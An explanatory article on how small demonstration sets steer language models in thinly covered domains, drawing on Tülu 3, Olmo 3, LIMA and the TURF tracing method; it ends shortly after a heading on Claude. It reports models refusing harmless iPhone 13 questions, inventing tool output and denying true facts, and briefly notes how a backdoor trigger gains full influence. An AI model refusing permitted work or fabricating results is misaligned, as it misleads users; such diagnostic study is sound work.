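# How small sets of training examples decide what language models do in thinly covered domains

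## What are demonstration sets, and when is a domain poorly covered?

A large language model starts out as a program that predicts text. Developers turn it into an assistant by training it further on examples of what an assistant should do. The most common kind of example is a demonstration, which pairs a prompt with an answer for the model to imitate. A demonstration set is a collection of these, usually with a single purpose, such as teaching the model to solve school math problems or to refuse dangerous requests.

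Developers train a current assistant on millions of demonstrations, with a hundred thousand on some subjects and only a few dozen on others. Those few dozen can sometimes determine how the model behaves on their subject. This lets developers steer a model with little effort, but it also means that a few mistaken or malicious examples can change its behavior. How much a small set matters depends on the rest of the training data, which developers introduce in stages.

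### The stages of training

Commercial developers rarely publish their training data. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, the write-up of an open recipe for turning pretrained models into assistants, noted that none of the top fifty models on the ChatBotArena leaderboard that November had released its post-training data. So most of the detailed evidence comes from a handful of open models. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, documented every stage of a model family from the Allen Institute for AI. Its reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think, gives a sense of the proportions (a token is a word or a piece of one):

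| Stage | What one item looks like | Amount for Olmo 3 Think |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | A web page, a file of code, an academic paper | Up to 5.9 trillion tokens |
| Mid-training | The same, plus synthetic problems, question-and-answer text and worked reasoning | 100 billion tokens |
| Supervised fine-tuning | A prompt and one answer | About 2.27 million examples |
| Preference training | A prompt and two answers, one marked as better | 200,000 pairs |
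| Reinforcement learning | A prompt and a way of scoring answers | About 105,000 prompts |

Pretraining repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that comes next in a document. Very few of these documents were written to show how an assistant should behave. A model's pretraining prior is what it would tend to do after pretraining alone.

*OctoThinker* (2025) notes that the term "mid-training" has no agreed definition and tentatively traces it to an OpenAI job description from mid-2024. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines it by size, as an intermediate stage with less data than pretraining and more than what follows. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists mathematics, coding, reasoning and handling long documents as abilities that developers use it to strengthen. Mid-training data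 can also include demonstrations, which a count of the fine-tuning set alone would miss. About 6% of Olmo 3's mid-training tokens are instruction data, including some 1.45 million documents from Tülu 3's demonstrations with the chat formatting removed.

Supervised fine-tuning is the main home of demonstrations. The usual training loss for one of them is

−Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁),

where x is the prompt and yₜ is the t-th token of the answer. The sum runs over the answer only, so the model gets no credit for predicting the prompt. It learns to give this sort of answer when this sort of prompt comes up. People write few of the answers now. Two earlier reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, generated many of those for Olmo 3 Think.

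A preference pair carries its information in the difference between two answers. Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 both use direct preference optimization, which maximizes

log σ( β log[π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x)] − β log[π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x)] ).

Here y₊ is the better answer and y₋ the worse, π is the model in training, π₀ is the model before this stage, σ is the logistic function, and β sets how strongly the comparison counts. Training makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. For Olmo 3 Think, Ettinger and colleagues took each better answer from a Qwen 3 model with 32 billion parameters and each worse answer from one with 0.6 billion, without anyone judging the pairs individually. By then, training Olmo 3 only to imitate the larger model's answers had started to make it worse, but pairing those answers with worse ones improved it.

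In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answer instead of being given one, and a checker scores it. For mathematics, the checker compares the answer with a reference solution. For code, it runs test cases, and for instructions such as a word limit, it runs small functions that check whether the reply complies. For open-ended chat, another language model rates the reply. A subject enters this stage only if someone has collected prompts on it and found a way to score the replies.

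### One mix, many datasets

Developers combine many datasets into the post-training mix, which turns the text predictor into an assistant. Tülu 3's 939,344 demonstrations come from 19 datasets. The largest holds 149,960 synthetic mathematics problems. Others hold 100,000 real conversations with chatbots, 10,983 requests that a model should not comply with, and 5,000 tasks about tables. The smallest has 24 "hardcoded" prompts with handwritten answers, each repeated ten times. More recent mixes are larger and have more parts. *Jais 3* (2026), the technical report on a family of Arabic-centered models, describes a fine-tuning mix of 22.2 million examples in 138 separately weighted entries.

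Developers choose what goes into a demonstration set largely by looking at benchmarks. Lambert and colleagues looked for skills on which their model trailed the best models, gathered or generated data for each skill separately, and then merged the data. Ettinger and colleagues added each category of data in turn to a base of 100,000 examples and measured the effect on their test suite. This is a sensible way to build a model, but it probably leaves gaps in subjects that no benchmark tests, because developers won't see a score fall when the data is missing. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, call the separate datasets "chunks" and point out that developers may never audit the combined set.

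### Coverage, global share and local share

Coverage is the number of examples in the training mix that are relevant to a given kind of request. Suppose a mix of one million examples contains 200 on pipe organ repair, all from one dataset. That dataset's global share, its fraction of the whole mix, is 200 / 1,000,000, or 0.02%. Its local share, its fraction of the examples relevant to organ repair, is 200 / 200, or 100%. If chat logs elsewhere in the mix turn out to contain 300 more examples on organ repair, the global share is still 0.02%, but the local share falls to 200 / 500, or 40%.

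A developer running an eye down a table of datasets sees global shares, and by that measure the organ set is a rounding error. But a user with a question about organ pipes may get an answer that owes a great deal to it. (Someone planting a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a chosen feature of the prompt sets off, can pick a feature found in no other example and so start with a local share of 100%.)

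Organ repair is a low-coverage domain in this invented mix. It is also a coverage gap if the model's behavior there matters, as it would if the subject were drug doses for a rare disease.

Coverage is harder to count in practice. Tülu 3's hardcoded set has a coverage of 24 or 240, depending on whether repeats count. The unit also matters. *Jais 3* includes 12,255 synthetic multi-turn conversations, which make up about 0.06% of the fine-tuning examples but 0.19% of the tokens, because they are long. The biggest judgment is where a domain begins and ends, since a mix can contain many examples of tool use but none for the particular tool a user has just connected.

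### Thin after pretraining, or thin throughout

A domain can be thinly covered in post-training data even when pretraining covers it well. Organ repair is plausibly an example, since there are manuals and forums about it. A model would have learned the facts and how people tend to discuss them, and would lack only demonstrations of how an assistant should answer questions about them. Other domains are thinly covered in pretraining too, and a small demonstration set may then have to teach the facts as well as how to answer.

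It is often hard to tell which case applies because, although post-training sets are small enough to search, pretraining data runs to trillions of tokens. Ettinger and colleagues also complain that most reinforcement-learning research builds on open-weight models whose developers do not disclose their pretraining or mid-training data.

A model's own identity is a clear example of a low-coverage domain. Only 290 of the 2.27 million demonstrations for Olmo 3 Think are identity prompts, a global share of about 0.013%. Pretraining can add little, because people wrote those documents before the model existed, though the documents may contain plenty about other assistants. Developers then raise the local share further by removing competing examples. Ettinger and colleagues filtered out examples that mentioned other model developers. *Jais 3* describes a search of data reused from an earlier model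 for records in which the assistant might identify as some other model. Name matching flagged 790,000 records, and the team deleted all of them, although an automated judge confirmed only 27,120. After such filtering, a few hundred examples can be nearly all the model gets about what it is. In Tülu 3's case, Murray and colleagues found that these examples also affected its answers about other companies' models.

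Languages with little written text are usually thinly covered at both stages. Olmo 3 Think has one dataset labeled multilingual, with 98,597 prompts, so a language that makes up 1% of it gets about a thousand demonstrations from that source. According to *Jais 3*, even Arabic, with more than 400 million speakers, had far too little natural text for the planned training, and the team made up much of the shortfall with translated and synthetic text. Some of the shortage comes from how text is processed. The team's default quality filters would have removed every document in Arabizi, the Latin-letter spelling of Arabic that people use in messages, because the rules expected Arabic script.

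Whether a new kind of tool use is well covered depends on how finely one divides the domain. The fine-tuning mix for the ordinary chat version of Olmo 3 includes 227,579 tool-use demonstrations, over 10% of the total. Only about 29,000 of them involve real tools, and those use just 11 functions. Ettinger and colleagues worried that a model trained on so few functions might not cope with unfamiliar tools, so they had language models invent about 200,000 further sessions with 42,600 simulated functions. Earlier training stages may not fill the gaps. *MidTool* (2026) compared its own collection of tool-use documents with a standard web corpus and with Olmo 3's mid-training mix, and found regions of its collection that neither covers well. The comparison is a plot of 2,000 sampled texts per dataset, so it is suggestive at best.

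### When does a set dominate a domain?

A set with a local share of 100% may still not control the model's behavior, because the model might have behaved the same way without it, from its pretraining prior or by analogy with other demonstrations. Showing that a set dominates a domain therefore requires an experiment. The experimenter retrains the model without the set (or with the set altered) and measures its behavior in the domain, then repeats this several times, each time removing the same number of randomly chosen examples instead. The set dominates the domain if removing or altering it changes the behavior clearly more than removing random examples does.

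Work on data attribution, which traces a model's behavior back to training examples, uses the same logic. *GUDA* (2026), a paper on image generators, defines a group's influence by how the model would behave if the group had been absent from training. *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* (2026), also on images, adds the random control. Removing the examples its method scored highest shifted the retrained models further and more coherently than random deletion on the same scale. For language models, *DATE-LM* (2025) started from training data with corrupted facts, such as Canada in place of Italy. For each method tested, it removed the ten highest-ranked examples per entity and retrained the model. The model repeated the false facts less often after removals guided by data attribution than after those guided by simpler baselines.

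The control matters because retraining is noisy. Lambert and colleagues fine-tuned their 70-billion-parameter model three times, changing only the random seed, and its average score ranged from 70.0 to 72.6. They also fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter model without the safety datasets. Its safety score fell from 93.1 to 74.7, while most other skills stayed about the same. They did not remove an equal number of random examples for comparison, and the safety data was a large set (about 111,000 examples, 12% of the mix). Still, it is hard to believe that removing a random 12% would have lowered the safety score by 18 points without much change in most other skills. Noise could, however, explain a shift of two or three points after removing 200 examples, so random controls are indispensable there. These controls take a lot of computing, because each one requires another fine-tuning run, and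 one run of the 70-billion-parameter model took 64 processors 50 hours.

Rewriting a demonstration set to test its influence can give a different result from removing it. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied four open models of 1 to 7 billion parameters, mainly to see how often they declined to answer questions that have no reliable answer. They ranked the demonstrations with influence functions, which estimate how a tiny change in one example's weight would shift the model, then changed 2.5% of the data from one end of the ranking or the other. Deleting those examples or doubling their weight had erratic effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting the answers while keeping the prompts made the models decline more or less often, as intended, and had a much larger effect than rewriting random examples.

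Redundancy probably explains part of this. A large mix holds many other examples that bear on whether to decline, and they can make up for the deleted ones. A low-coverage domain has few such examples, so deletion should have a larger effect there. Rewriting also adds new content to the mix, so a change in behavior afterward shows that examples in those positions can influence the model, but not whether the original answers caused the original behavior. Removing the original examples and comparing the effect with that of removing a random set is better evidence of that.

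## How few examples can change a model's general behavior?

The best-known evidence that a few examples can change a language model comes from experiments in which those examples were the model's only fine-tuning data. They made up 100% of the fine-tuning data on every subject, and only the pretraining prior could counteract them. These experiments are therefore a good test of how little data can change a model, but a poor guide to what the same data would do in a mix of a million examples.

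### Eighty texts and GPT-3

In 2021, OpenAI's GPT-3 was still just a text predictor, and its answers on sensitive subjects could be appalling. When asked how to treat cancer, it generated text promoting a diet of meat and fat and claiming that oncologists learn almost nothing about nutrition. In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, Solaiman and Dennison (2021) tried to change such answers with a small set of demonstrations. They chose eight categories, including health, relationships and terrorism, and wrote a position on each. Their position on health, for example, was that the model should not diagnose or prescribe.

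OpenAI's *Improving language model behavior by training on a curated dataset* (2021) describes a dataset of 80 questions, with answers of 40 to 340 words. Seventy questions were on broad topics such as history, science and housing policy, and only ten addressed categories in which the model had done badly. A professional writer wrote the answers, because an earlier attempt with answers by one of the researchers had produced substandard output. The dataset was about 120 kilobytes, or about 0.00002% of GPT-3's 570 gigabytes of training data (the post prints a percentage a hundred times too small).

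Human raters scored answers to 40 test questions from 1 to 5 for how well they matched the positions, without knowing which model had written each answer. For the largest model, the average over the eight categories rose from about 2.9 to 3.9. Its rating rose from 2.55 to 4.35 on human characteristics, such as beauty and likability, but only from 3.26 to 3.47 on terrorism. Each category had just five questions, with three answers to each, so some of the variation between categories may be noise.

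Solaiman and Dennison also fine-tuned control models on 100 passages of ordinary well-written prose. The control models' toxicity scores fell between those of the original models and those of the models fine-tuned on the 80 answers, so good prose alone accounts for part of the improvement. The control passages weren't questions and answers, though, so it's hard to separate the effect of the answers' values from the effect of their measured, explanatory tone.

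The 80 training texts had a large effect even though 34 of the 40 test questions had no close counterpart among them. Solaiman and Dennison guessed that the model was drawing on similar text from pretraining, and warned that the method might therefore work poorly for cultures with little text in the pretraining data. In preliminary trials, punctuation, answer length and success in addressing the question had mostly leveled off at around 60 examples. These measures concern form, so the trials don't show that 60 examples are enough to teach a set of values.

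### A thousand examples make an assistant

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tried to make a general assistant this way. They fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter pretrained model, LLaMA, on 1,000 demonstrations, with no preference training or reinforcement learning. They varied the prompts as much as they could but kept the answers in one style, that of a helpful assistant. Of the 1,000 examples, 750 came from online communities: 400 from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow and 150 from a Reddit forum for fiction. The team wrote another 200 and took the last 50 from an existing collection of language tasks.

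Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers with other models' answers on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's answer as good as GPT-4's or better 43% of the time. The figure was 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. LIMA also beat a version of the same LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. In tests on a smaller LLaMA, with ChatGPT as the judge, training on up to sixteen times as much Stack Exchange data made no difference to quality, but filtering for better answers and using more varied prompts both helped.

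One experiment with LIMA bears more directly on thin coverage. The model's original training set contained no multi-turn conversations, and in six of ten live conversations it failed to follow the user's request within three exchanges. Zhou and colleagues added 30 multi-turn dialogues, retrained from the pretrained model and held ten more conversations from the same prompts. The share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. Ten conversations is a small test, and nothing suggests that the graders were blind to which version they were grading, but such a large drop in failures is hard to attribute to chance.

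The other experiment tested answers with a prescribed structure, such as an article that must contain certain sections. LIMA handled these unreliably until the team added six such examples to its training data, one of them a product page with set headings. It could then write a marketing plan with all the sections a user had asked for, although no training example contained a marketing plan. The evidence is only a few test questions, two of which Zhou and colleagues include in the paper.

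Including thirteen examples of refusing harmful requests in a training set of 1,000 had a less impressive result. The model responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. When a user proposed slipping something into the food of a neighbor's barking dog, the model explained how to give the dog Benadryl. We can't tell how much the thirteen examples contributed, because there was no comparison with a model trained on only the other 987.

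### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues took these results as support for their superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining". Alignment then only has to teach the model "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". Pretraining text contains quarrels, advertisements, encyclopedia entries and patient explanations, and on this view alignment mostly gets the model to write like the patient explanations. If the hypothesis is right, a small set of examples should be enough to do this.

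Later work extended the idea to harder tasks. *LIMO* (2025) reports 57.1% on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, and 94.8% on the MATH benchmark after fine-tuning on 817 examples. It argues that recent models are pretrained on so much mathematics (3.7 trillion tokens for Llama 3) that they mainly need to learn how to use it. For agents, *LIMI* (2025) reports 73.5% on AgencyBench after training on 78 examples, well ahead of models trained on 10,000. The counts aren't quite comparable across studies, since one of *LIMO*'s detailed chains of reasoning can contain much more information than a short answer about beauty.

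### Style saturates sooner than reasoning

Chat quality may be the easy case. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned pretrained Llama and Mistral models on growing amounts of data for one task at a time: mathematics, coding, following instructions, and questions that require chaining two facts. Scores roughly followed a power law,

P ∝ D^(1/b),

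where P is accuracy, D is the number of examples and b is a constant fitted to each model and task. If b were 5, ten times the data would multiply the score by about 1.6. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the curve has to flatten eventually, but more data generally kept helping up to the largest sets they tried (2,700 to 15,000 examples, depending on the task).

They also had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, sort the wrong answers by type of mistake. After about 100 examples, formatting errors had largely stopped falling, while reasoning errors continued to fall. So the hypothesis looks right about style, but a model that learns to sound like a math tutor from a hundred examples needs more of them to become a good one.

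This also casts doubt on LIMA's headline result. Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 grade-school math problems. On the math benchmark GSM8K, the LIMA copy got 14.7% right and the math copy 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o, using LIMA's own instructions for judges, preferred the LIMA copy's answers 84.4% of the time and the math copy's 0.24% of the time. GPT-4o favored the more accurate model on the two-fact questions, so preferences aren't always misleading. But LIMA's comparison with GPT-4 measured only preferences, so it provides little evidence about whether LIMA's answers were correct.

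Fine-tuning can add knowledge too. Raghavendra and colleagues trained Llama 3 on 100 news events from after its pretraining data ended, then asked it questions that required one more step of reasoning. For example, after learning which artist was most streamed in 2023, the model had to name her father. Accuracy on such questions rose from 12% to 37%, and from 27% to 55% for a copy already trained on multistep questions. These gains are hard to explain under a strict reading of the hypothesis.

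### Shallow and deep changes

A language model turns the text so far into an internal state, and a final linear layer converts that state into a score for each possible next token. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, used this division to separate shallow changes from deep ones. They froze all but the final layer of pretrained LLaMA 2 models and trained that layer to match the next-token probabilities of LLaMA 2-Chat, the aligned version. They count whatever the model gains this way as superficial, because the training affects which words it chooses but not how it processes the text.

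Here are the results for the model with 7 billion parameters, including a version fine-tuned on LIMA's data:

| Version of LLaMA 2 7B | Math accuracy (GSM8K) | Harm score (lower is better) | True and informative answers (TruthfulQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 3.7% | 3.84 | 34% |
| Fine-tuned on LIMA's data | 5.8% | 4.63 | 42% |
| New final layer only | 14.0% | 1.00 | 66% |
| Aligned chat model | 23.0% | 1.00 | 68% |

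Across this model and a larger one, the new final layer recovered all of the chat model's gains in safety, 78% of those in truthfulness and 58% of those in mathematics. A problem about a bakery bill illustrates the shortfall in mathematics. With the new layer, the model laid out the steps as neatly as the chat model and got each of them right, but then added $204, $160 and $330 to get $894 instead of $694. So alignment involves both kinds of change, in proportions that depend on the task.

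LIMA's data included refusals but still made the model more harmful than it had been after pretraining alone. Perhaps training on a thousand examples of helpful answers also taught it to answer harmful questions. The safety gains were shallow enough to fit in the final layer, but LIMA's small set did not produce them. The word "superficial" tends to blur the difference between how deep a change goes and how many examples it takes.

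### Counting bits instead of examples

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, trace much of the dispute to undefined terms such as "knowledge" and "capabilities". They propose to measure how much information it takes to adapt a model to a task. A task T, in their definition, has a set of possible inputs and outputs, a probability distribution over the inputs, and a rule for scoring outputs. A program's score is its expected score on an input drawn from that distribution. The complexity of the task at a target score δ, given a model with weights θ, is the length of the shortest program that uses the model and reaches the target:

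C(T, δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P, θ) ≥ δ }.

The hypothesis is then that many useful tasks would require a very long program if done from scratch, but only a short one once a pretrained model is available.

Nobody can compute the shortest program, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues built many programs and recorded their lengths and scores. Some put a few examples in the model's prompt. Others fine-tuned the model on a compressed subset of the training data or added a small block of new weights. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) brought the pretrained 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2% on GSM8K. Unaided, the pretrained models they tested had scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. A 151-kilobyte program brought Olmo 3 to 78.4%, and much longer programs barely improved on that.

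The pretrained Olmo 3 with 7 billion parameters needed about 5 million bits to reach its best math score, while the post-trained version gained little beyond about 10,000 bits. On this account, pretraining makes good performance possible, and post-training reduces the number of bits needed to reach it. Part of the effect may have a simpler cause, since the post-training data included the GSM8K training set.

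This framework handles the objection about growing data fairly well. Because the target score is part of the definition, a model can reach 72% with very little information and still need much more for the last few points. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also found that retraining the final layer, as in Chen and colleagues' test, gives programs that are neither short nor especially accurate. They see no reason to equate "superficial" with what one linear layer can learn.

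But the restated hypothesis is also harder to refute. It sets no limit on how long a "short" program may be, and the measurements are upper bounds, so they can show that a short program is enough for a task but not that a task needs a long one. They also leave out the work of finding the program, and the fact that a particular 545 bytes work very well doesn't mean that any 545 bytes would.

### What an average can hide

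Nearly all of these studies average a model's performance over many requests. If a subject accounted for 1% of LIMA's 300 test prompts, failing all three of its prompts would lower the model's score by one percentage point. Task complexity is also defined by an average, the expected score, so a program could reach 90% while failing every request on a subject that comes up once in a thousand requests. *Fine-tuning Large Language Models with Limited Data* (Szep, Rueckert and colleagues, 2026) surveys practical work on scarce data, but that work is about adapting a model to a specialized domain or a low-resource language. This leaves open how a small set of examples affects a model's behavior on one rare subject when the set is only part of a much larger mix.

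Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, studied how well language models judge whether a person or an AI wrote a German text. Simple classifiers could read the answer from the internal states of six pretrained models and their post-trained versions, but the models' own answers were poor and often ranked the texts backward. Laubrock then added 2,000 correctly labeled judgments of news texts to otherwise identical fine-tuning data. The answers improved on newspaper articles and textbook summaries but became reliably worse than chance on chat messages, where the model rated human messages as more likely to be AI-written than AI messages. The internal states for the texts themselves hardly changed, much as the superficial alignment hypothesis would predict, even though the answers did.

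## What have small sets done in real training mixes?

Tülu 3's demonstrations are all public, so anyone can search them for the cause of an odd answer from the model. Murray and colleagues did this for a range of odd answers. They found that two sets, of about 220 and 250 examples, led Tülu 3 to sometimes credit its maker with other companies' models and sometimes deny true statements about who invented what.

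### Two small sets in Tülu 3

The mix includes 220 prompts that teach the model who it is, with answers naming the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) as its maker. They make up about 0.023% of the mix's 939,344 demonstrations. The 220 may be 22 of the mix's 24 hardcoded prompts, each repeated ten times, in which case the model saw only 22 different examples.

When a user asks who made Claude, Tülu 3 sometimes answers Ai2. Tülu 3 is built on Meta's Llama 3.1, whose pretraining data runs to December 2023, nine months after Claude came out. The model could have learned the right answer from that data, but nine months of documents may not have been enough to give it a strong prior about who makes Claude.

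According to Murray and colleagues, the 220 prompts are the only prompts about identity in the mix, so their local share is 100% for questions about the model's own identity. Their local share for questions about who made any AI model depends on how many examples name the makers of other models, which Murray and colleagues don't count separately.

The roughly 250 examples about inventions belong to CoCoNot, a dataset of about 11,000 prompts meant to teach the model to push back against users and reject false premises. One example asks when James Watt invented the airplane, and the answer is that he didn't. Tülu 3 learned to deny such claims, but it also denies some true ones. If a user asks when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it replies that he didn't invent it.

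The global share is 250 / 939,344, or about 0.027%. The local share among invention questions is unknown, because nobody has published a count of ordinary invention questions elsewhere in the mix. It would be 100% if there were none, 50% if there were 250 and 20% if there were 1,000. If the domain is instead all requests that the model should push back on, the invention examples make up at most 250 / 11,000, or 2.3%. The failure on Franklin suggests that the narrower domain of invention questions matters more, since the model responded to the form of the question regardless of whether the premise was true.

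An even smaller set may explain why Tülu 3 refuses to answer harmless questions about the iPhone 13. A keyword search turned up several demonstrations in which the assistant refuses to give technical details of the phone. They were presumably meant to teach the model to protect confidential information, but it seems to have learned to refuse questions about the iPhone 13. Ten such examples would make up about 0.001% of the whole training mix. But the evidence is weaker than for the inventions, because Murray and colleagues didn't retrain the model without these examples.

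### How TURF traces an answer to its data

A keyword search works for "iPhone 13" because the phrase is rare and easy to guess. Often the relevant feature of a prompt, such as its tone or layout, is less obvious. Murray and colleagues built TURF (Tracing Unintended Responses via Features) for these cases. It uses only text, unlike attribution methods that rely on a model's gradients or internal states.

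TURF first indexes the training data. A language model writes ten short descriptions of every prompt (such as "uses formal vocabulary") and ten of every answer (such as "provides code examples"). An embedding model turns each description into a list of 4,096 numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard clustering algorithm then sorts the 9.4 million prompt descriptions into 25,000 clusters. For example, "informal tone" and "casual register" go in the same cluster. Embedding whole prompts worked less well because it was hard to separate a prompt's topic from its wording.

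Given a bad answer and the prompt that produced it, TURF goes through four steps:

1. A language model describes the answer in ten phrases without knowing what is wrong with it. A second one, which does know, picks the three phrases that best account for the failure. (When a single model did both jobs, it tended to produce useless descriptions such as "didn't follow instructions".)
2. For each of the three phrases, TURF finds the 1,000 most similar answer descriptions in the training data.
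3. It looks up the prompts that went with those answers and counts how often each cluster of prompt descriptions appears among them. This is the cluster's hit count.
4. It describes the failing prompt in ten phrases as well and matches each to its nearest cluster. The phrase whose cluster has the most hits is the suspected cause.

Suppose a user asks for an explanation of mergesort, a sorting algorithm, in ten words or fewer and without code, and the model replies with a long program. Of the 1,000 matches, 847 were in the cluster for prompts that mention a programming concept, and 3 were in the cluster for prompts in Korean. We would then suspect that mentioning a programming concept triggered the code, and the matching training examples are the ones to inspect.

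For the identity failure, TURF retrieved 212 prompts that ask about the creator of an AI model. Murray and colleagues explain that this is lower than 847 because the mix has only 220 identity prompts. TURF always retrieves 1,000 matches, so when a set is small, most of them have to come from elsewhere. Comparing the count with chance is more informative, since a random 1,000 examples from the mix would contain 0.23 identity prompts on average, and 212 is about 900 times that.

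TURF ranks features by raw count and doesn't make this comparison, so a feature that is common throughout the mix can rank high even if it has little to do with the failure. A small set that caused the failure could rank below such a feature.

There is also a gap between what a hit count measures and what a model learns. The count estimates P(feature | answer), the fraction of such answers whose prompts had the feature. Training pushes a model toward something closer to P(answer | feature), the fraction of prompts with the feature that got such an answer. By Bayes' rule,

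P(answer | feature) = P(feature | answer) × P(answer) / P(feature).

Suppose a mix has 100,000 answers full of code, and 83% of them respond to formally worded prompts. If the mix has 400,000 formal prompts in all, about 21% of them got code. If it has 90,000, about 92% did. The hit count would be about 830 in both cases, so it can't show how strongly the data links a feature to a behavior, let alone that the link caused a failure. It is still a good way to decide which examples to look at.

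### Retraining on the invention examples

For the inventions, Murray and colleagues did test the cause. They trained models on versions of the mix that varied how many false invention claims the model was taught to deny and how many true ones it was taught to answer normally. They then measured how often each model denied true claims. Removing the false claims reduced these mistaken denials, and so did adding true ones.

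Every version still denied more than 90% of false claims, so the developers could have avoided the failure with little loss of the behavior they wanted. The model could probably have learned the intended lesson from much less data or from other parts of the mix, and the examples may have done more harm than good.

The experiment doesn't fully meet the test for dominance described earlier, because it has no runs that remove equal numbers of random examples. But removing denials and adding ordinary answers each reduced the failure, and retraining noise is unlikely to explain both results.

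A second series of models suggests that the 250 examples were not solely responsible. The number of false invention claims again varied, but half of the runs left out the CoCoNot dataset, and those models denied true claims less often. Most of CoCoNot has nothing to do with inventions, so a general habit of contradicting users seems to have added to the effect of the invention examples. Local share is therefore not a complete explanation, because thousands of examples on other subjects would have affected how the model answered even if the 250 had been the only ones about inventions.

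The model also denied true claims less often when other exchanges came before the invention question. This held even when those exchanges were themselves denials of inventions, which one might expect to encourage the habit. Murray and colleagues guess that the model had learned to respond this way to a short, bare question, and that any preceding text made the prompt less like those it had trained on. If so, the 250 examples controlled a narrower domain than "questions about inventions". A developer who tests only with long conversations could easily miss the failure.

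These retraining runs stopped after supervised fine-tuning, so they don't show how much of the effect would survive full training. The finished Tülu 3 still has the failure, so preference training and reinforcement learning didn't remove it. No comparable experiment exists for the identity prompts. It is hard to think of any other reason why a model would say that Ai2 made Claude, but only retraining could show how many of the 220 examples are needed to produce that answer, or whether the later stages of training contributed.

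### Associations from larger datasets

Most of the failures traced in Tülu 3 have bigger datasets behind them. For comparison:

| What Tülu 3 does | Likely source | Global share | Retraining test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credits Ai2 with other companies' models | 220 identity prompts | 0.023% | No |
| Denies true claims about inventions | About 250 denials of false claims | 0.027% | Yes |
| Invents the output of a math tool | One math dataset, about 64,000 examples | 6.8% | No |
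| Ends math solutions with "I hope it is correct" | More than 100,000 two-part math problems | More than 10% | Yes |

The invented tool output comes from the NuminaMath dataset. About 23% of its prompts contain LaTeX, a markup language for typesetting formulas, compared with 0.07% in the other math datasets. 65% of its answers use SymPy, a Python library for algebra. Tülu 3 has no access to Python, so when it imitates these answers, it has to make up the library's output.

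Murray and colleagues tested the link by adding LaTeX markup to math questions without changing their meaning. The model's use of SymPy rose by 50%, and its accuracy fell because the results it invented were often wrong. The effect persisted even after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to math problems.

Math is one of the best-covered subjects in the mix, yet almost all the math prompts with LaTeX come from NuminaMath, which has about 14,700 of them. If the other math datasets had 300,000 prompts between them, only about 210 would contain LaTeX, and NuminaMath's local share would be nearly 99%. So a large dataset can monopolize a feature in much the same way that a small one monopolizes a subject. A developer who sorts the data by subject would have a decent chance of noticing that only one dataset covers the model's identity, but would see several math datasets and have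 no reason to worry.

Tülu 3 also writes unrequested code when a prompt uses very formal language. TURF found 831 hits for prompts with "highly formal and elaborate vocabulary". The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the data, and 85% of those uses come from a single coding dataset. The coding prompts happened to favor such words, and nobody intended to teach the model to answer formal English with code. The word count makes the association plausible, but it wasn't tested by retraining, and the earlier caution about common features applies.

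In a better-controlled test, Murray and colleagues put 1,500 logic questions into the format of Tülu 3's data-extraction tasks, which have headings such as "Context:" and require brief answers like "YES". They didn't ask for brief answers, but Tülu 3's replies still became 70% shorter. It often gave a single word with no reasoning, and its accuracy dropped by 14%. The format barely affected Qwen2, a model of similar size from another developer, so the questions hadn't simply become harder.

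The closing phrase "I hope it is correct" is harmless, which makes it convenient to study. In the training data, 93% of two-part math problems with the parts numbered 1 and 2 have answers that end with it. Murray and colleagues found that models trained on the same problems with the phrase deleted never used it, and that when they mixed problems with and without the phrase, its frequency in the models' answers shifted with the proportions. The invention experiment gave a similar result with a few hundred examples, so balancing seems to work at both scales, though the larger one takes far more data. A few hundred true invention claims would match the false ones, but balancing an association that runs through 100,000 examples might require rewriting a tenth of the mix.

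Some of the failures simply come from bad data. In one demonstration, the response to a question about getting a child interested in reading is a short story titled "Alex's Literary Adventure". The data contains many similar demonstrations, and Tülu 3 sometimes answers simple questions with fiction.

Later training doesn't reliably remove these effects. Murray and colleagues measured several learned associations after each stage of Tülu 3's post-training, including a tendency to give shorter answers in Malay and Indonesian than in English. Some grew stronger and others weaker, but in general they didn't disappear. Tülu 3 comes in versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, all fine-tuned on the same demonstrations. The smallest model learned the associations most consistently, but the largest had them too.

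### Business training in Claude Opus 4.7

Commercial models have similar failures. When a user asks Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 5+8=13, it replies that this is incorrect and that the correct answer is 5+8=13. The failure depends heavily on small changes in wording. In 20 trials of each version, Haiku answered no every time to "Does 2+5=7?" and never to "Can 2+5=7?" This looks a lot like the Franklin failure, and a set of unbalanced corrections could be the cause, but that is only a guess because outsiders can't trace these failures to training data.

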